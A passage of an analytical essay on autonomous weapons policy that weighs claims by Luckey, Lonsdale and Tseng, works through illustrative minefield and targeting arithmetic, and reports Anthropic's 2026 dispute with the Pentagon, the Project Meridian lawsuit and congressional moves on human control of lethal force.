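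This objection is weak against an anti-tank mine. Nobody considers the passengers when a mine that can't tell a bus from a tank destroys their bus, and they would surely prefer one that let them pass. The objection is stronger against a weapon that uses clothing or movement to classify people as fighters or civilians. Luckey could reply that frightened soldiers misjudge people too, and that if the machine killed fewer innocent people, refusing to use it would mean more innocent deaths. Anyone who opposes such a weapon on grounds of dignity has to say how many extra deaths they would accept to avoid using it. A ban on software that selects people as targets would address most of this concern and still permit a mine that lets buses pass.

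### If better mines lead to more minefields

In an invented example, 95 civilian vehicles and five tanks cross a field in a month, and the field has enough mines to hit them all. Blind mines would hit all 95 civilian vehicles. Mines with a sensor that mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks and correctly identifies 90% of tanks would hit, on average, about two civilian vehicles and four or five tanks. The example shows how much the gain depends on where and how often an army uses the mines.

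| | Civilian vehicles hit | Tanks hit |
|---|---|---|
| One field, blind mines | 95 | 5 |
| One field, mines with sensors | about 2 | 4.5 |
| 50 fields, mines with sensors | 95 | 225 |

In one field, the sensor saves about 93 civilian vehicles. If commanders then lay 50 times as many fields because the mines seem safe, civilian losses return to 95 vehicles. The increase in fields that cancels the gain is one divided by the false-alarm rate, so with 10% false alarms, ten times as many fields would be enough. Luckey could fairly reply that the 50 fields also stop 225 tanks, so far fewer civilian vehicles are lost for each tank stopped than before. Whether the extra fields are justified depends on whether they prevented worse harm or only spread mines to places where nobody would otherwise have laid them.

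The result also depends on the mix of traffic. If 950 civilian vehicles use the road for every five tanks, a weapon with the same sensor hits 19 civilian vehicles and 4.5 tanks. About four in five of the vehicles it hits are civilian, even though the sensor still recognizes 98% of civilian vehicles correctly.

There are signs that mines will become more common, though not because of better sensors. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began to leave the Ottawa treaty in 2025. The US Army's Volcano dispenser can spread up to 960 mines over about 32 acres. In May 2026, soldiers in Michigan had a driverless version lay two minefields without human help (Sampson, 2026, *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*). This automation protects the Army's soldiers but doesn't help a mine recognize a bus. Schwarz asks whether current military practice is likely to lead to a more violent future,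 which Luckey's comparison of one mine with another doesn't address.

### Accuracy is not the same as distinction

The second premise needs evidence that software can tell military targets from civilians. Luckey gave the example of a destroyer, telling the Hoover interviewer that its heat, outline, electronic emissions and wake make it unmistakable, and that he would bet his life on every detection. He is probably right about destroyers, which are huge and have few civilian look-alikes. Small armed boats like those in Lonsdale's battle would be much harder to identify.

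Luckey also said that engineers can build AI that, unlike a chatbot, responds in exactly the same way every time. That makes a weapon easier to test, but its responses can still be wrong, since a landmine that cannot identify its target is just as consistent. Engineers can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but they cannot yet write a complete specification of what a civilian vehicle looks like through smoke, under camouflage netting or with soldiers hiding inside. Luckey gave no false-alarm rate, and he told listeners to take what he said "with a pound of salt" and ask the military people who use the weapons.

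Shield AI claims hit rates of 75% or more. A hit rate normally means the share of attacks that reach the chosen target. Distinction, the rule that attackers must tell military targets from civilians, depends on whether that choice was right. Suppose software sends 100 drones at 100 vehicles it classifies as military trucks, but ten are school buses. At a hit rate of 75%, the drones would hit seven or eight of the buses, and at 100% they would hit all ten.

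Better aim protects people near a target, which supports Luckey's point about smaller bombs. To support his point about the school bus, Anduril or the Pentagon would have to publish how often the software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones in bad weather and when an enemy is trying to fool it.

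## Who sets the limit, and what the firms do

### Where the three men agree

Luckey, Lonsdale and Tseng disagree about how much a weapon may do alone, but all three say the government should decide, not the company selling the weapon.

TechCrunch asked Lonsdale about his Hudson Institute remarks in October 2024. He replied that defense companies "don't make the policy, and don't want to make the policy," according to the extracts in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley Is Debating If AI Weapons Should Be Allowed To Decide*. He said making policy was the job of elected officials, who needed to educate themselves to do it well.

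In March 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, Luckey told the New York Post that anyone who wants a defense company to refuse customers the law allows it to serve wants a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). He cited Google, which in 2018 left Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. Luckey said such refusals would give technology executives more power over foreign policy than the president has.

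Maven's later history suggests otherwise. The Pentagon found other suppliers, and in 2026 it used Palantir's Maven software to pick targets in Iran. Google's refusal deprived the Pentagon of a contractor but did not change American policy. Luckey's worry is more justified when the government depends on one company it cannot replace.

Tseng trusts the same institutions. When the Masters of Scale host asked whether Shield AI checks that customers use its technology for just missions, he answered that the State Department governs exports and that he had never totally disagreed with it. He did not expect a big gap to open between the department's views and the company's, but said Shield AI "could take a look at" it if one did. He leaves a company slightly more room to refuse than Luckey does.

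### Tseng's company policy

In the same interview, Tseng called human decision-making "Shield AI policy" before he mentioned the Pentagon or NATO. A company policy could remain in place even if US policy changed. But he cited no document, and no contract term that customers must accept. His 2023 statement to the Senate described only compliance with Directive 3000.09. So outsiders cannot tell whether the company's policy means that a person approves each attack or that a commander releases the drones.

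This matters most abroad. Tseng said that about two-thirds of Shield AI's revenue in the previous year came from other countries. The directive does not bind those countries' forces, and Tseng said that allies may choose not to share what happens on a mission. Even if Shield AI wrote his rule into every foreign contract, it might never learn whether a customer had broken it.

Anduril's position also rests on what its founders and spokespeople have said in public. Trae Stephens, a co-founder, had wanted an accountable person in the loop. In 2024 a company spokesperson said he meant only that someone is accountable, not that a human should always make the decision. Luckey would find it hard to defend a contract term that stopped American forces from using a lawful weapon without human approval, because Anduril would then be setting limits beyond those in the law, which he had criticized.

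### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Anthropic makes Claude, a general-purpose language model. It loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Amodei refused on February 26, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

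On weapons, Amodei's main reason was reliability. In his public statement that day, he allowed that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but said that today's leading AI models were not reliable enough to power them. He would let a machine decide once it was good enough, so on the principle he is closer to Luckey than to Tseng. Luckey wants weapons software to be more predictable than a chatbot and might well agree that Claude should not aim a missile, but he and Amodei disagree about whether Anthropic may forbid that use.

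On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was "a significant supply chain risk," a label usually reserved for companies from hostile countries. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. By then OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, supplied most of the reasons. He wrote that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael said this raised concern that the company might disable its software. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic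 suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or "kill switch."

Michael's worry is reasonable, because a commander cannot have software stop working halfway through a raid when its supplier changes its mind. But if a ban is written into the contract, the commander knows in advance what the software may not be used for and has time to buy something else.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the Pentagon 2–1. The majority held that the law covers a supplier who manipulates a product to deny its function, whatever the motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. In dissent, Judge Henderson wrote that Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. In August, a California court had set aside a separate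 designation made under a narrower statute.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case because it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands until the court acts.

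The ruling also matters to Shield AI. If Tseng wrote into his American contracts that a person must approve every attack, that requirement would conflict with an "any lawful use" term because it is stricter than Pentagon policy. Judge Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. As things stand, a supplier can safely have a policy on human control only if it is no stricter than the Pentagon's, and that may be one reason to keep such a policy vague.

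### Lobbying, lessons for Congress and Project Meridian

Companies that say they leave policy to the government also try to influence it. Anduril and Palantir, which both have ties to Lonsdale, together spent more than $4 million on lobbying in roughly the first nine months of 2024, according to OpenSecrets figures cited by TechCrunch. The two companies also lobby on budgets and contracts, and the total doesn't show how much of the spending concerned autonomous weapons.

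Lonsdale gave better evidence at the Hudson Institute, where he said the technology sector had to "teach the Navy, teach the DoD, teach Congress" about AI to get ahead of China. Officials need technical help, and his simulated naval battle could provide some. But whoever designs the simulation also decides how often the boats mistake a ferry for an enemy, and if the boats never make that mistake, letting them fire at will appears to have no downside.

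Luckey now has a more direct role as a co-leader of Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the weapons and technologies that American forces will need. Hegseth commissioned the study on September 30, 2026, and its findings are due on January 28, 2027. The other leaders are Musk and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House of Representatives. All three work under Michael, the official who made the case against Anthropic.

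Hegseth said the project was "not about developing new strategies or new policies" (Terrill, 2026, *Anduril's Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles*). Yet in his memo he asks the group to identify weapons and propose how to start developing, testing and fielding them. Those choices limit later policy. If the Pentagon buys a million drones and trains a few hundred operators, it will not be able to have a person approve each attack, even if a future directive requires it. Purchasing advice can also favor the adviser. Days before the announcement, Luckey said in an interview that the United States should design missiles that car factories can make. If the Pentagon followed this advice, it would probably buy more from companies like his.

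Three watchdog groups, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, sued on November 2. In their *Complaint* (2026), they argued that the project is a federal advisory committee, which by law needs a charter, open meetings and a fair balance of members. They objected that Luckey, Musk and others have a financial stake in the recommendations, and that no announced member represents concerns about the risks of relying on AI in war. Forster (2026) reported in *Pentagon Pete's New Project Slammed as Brazen Self-Dealing* that the groups put Anduril's defense contracts at about $25 billion and those of Musk's SpaceX at about $8 billion.

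The Pentagon had given a partial reply before the suit, when NPR published McQue and Bowman's *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (2026). A spokesperson said that MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, is responsible for the analysis and recommendations and applies conflict-of-interest safeguards, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026). The department did not say whether Luckey and Musk were serving as government employees or contractors, and Anduril did not answer NPR's questions. In Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), Scott Amey of POGO said the Pentagon was trying to present the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service," which he thought did not fit Hegseth's memo.

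The value of MITRE's involvement depends on whether its analysts can reject what the leaders propose. Nothing so far shows that Luckey has used the project to loosen the rules on human control. But he helps choose the weapons that he says elected leaders should decide about, which gives him more say than an ordinary supplier has.

### American policy at the end of 2026

Hegseth's January order changed the Pentagon's contracts but not Directive 3000.09. The directive permits autonomous weapons that pass senior review, so the contract term "any lawful use" covers them, and a supplier that accepts the term can no longer rule them out. The update that the president ordered in June is due to replace the version of the directive that Tseng relied on in 2024.

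The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would have its own reasons to want more of these weapons. Creating the command would not settle how much the weapons may do alone, because it could operate thousands of drones and still have a person choose every target.

Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defense bill in June to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026). A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, the Arms Control Association reported in July (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Other proposals include the HALO Act and the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. The House has its own defense bill, H.R. 8800, and the two chambers must agree on one text. In October,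 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging them to include guardrails (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). On December 3, Congress was still deciding what to put in the bill (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, 2026).

The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" in the headline about Kelly's provision could also describe a weak rule. A commander who approves only the mission is ultimately responsible for what the drones hit, even if nobody checks any of the targets.

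In 2024 Tseng told TechCrunch that "Congress doesn't want" weapons that make the final decision to kill, and that "no one wants that." He was right that many lawmakers were uneasy, and the Senate committee's vote is the best evidence for his claim. But no law then required a person to approve each attack, and senators would have had little reason to write new rules in 2026 if everyone already agreed.

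"No one" was too strong. The Pentagon excluded a supplier that refused to drop its ban on lethal autonomous warfare, which shows that the department wanted to keep the option of using such weapons. It does not prove that the Pentagon means to field them soon, because it may mainly object to suppliers having a veto.

Tseng has also said that even America's adversaries claim to want people to make the decision to kill. China's public statements give him some support. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China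 leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

Even if both governments keep to Bessent's version, "involved" requires little, since an officer who switches on a tank-hunting munition is involved in what it does. Neither government has said how it would check the other's weapons, and an inspector could not easily tell from looking at a drone whether its software requires human approval before an attack.

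### What two products leave to a person

According to Tseng, Shield AI's V-BAT takes off vertically, flies for 13 hours and costs about $1 million. It does the surveillance work of a Predator drone, and commanders can watch its video from an operations center. Anduril's Bolt-M, announced in October 2024, is a small attack drone that soldiers can carry. Anduril said the drone's operator decides where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike.

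| | V-BAT with Hivemind | Bolt-M |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | flies the mission and coordinates with other drones | flies, tracks the chosen object and guides the attack |
| A person | sets the mission, and decides on any strike that follows from the video | picks the target and orders the strike |
| If the radio link fails | carries on with its mission | can still reach a target already chosen |

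By the Pentagon's definitions, Bolt-M used this way is semi-autonomous, because a person has selected the target. In this comparison, Anduril's Bolt-M builds in more of a human decision about killing than Shield AI's V-BAT does, although Luckey is the one who argues for letting machines decide. This is because Bolt-M is a weapon, while the V-BAT is mostly used for surveillance. Whoever acts on the V-BAT's video may use another company's missile, under rules that Shield AI doesn't write.

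Anduril's four steps are one way of operating the drone and do not rule out others. The drone's software already recognizes and follows objects. A customer who also wanted it to choose targets would need different software and, in the United States, probably a senior review, but not necessarily a different aircraft.

Tseng's rule is hardest to apply when Hivemind flies a one-way attack drone, which destroys its target by crashing into it. Hivemind can fly a V-BAT while a person makes every decision about force, but the last part of a one-way drone's flight is the attack, so software allowed to finish the flight unaided is also allowed to kill. Tseng said that two engineers using Shield AI's developer tools can now build an AI pilot for such a drone in under two weeks, which four years earlier would have taken 150 engineers 18 months.

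If those engineers work for a customer, they may also decide whether the drone waits for a person before its final dive. Shield AI could design its tools so that every attack pilot built with them needs a person to choose the target. That would turn its policy into a limit customers could not easily remove, but the company would have to persuade the Pentagon to accept that limit under an "any lawful use" contract.
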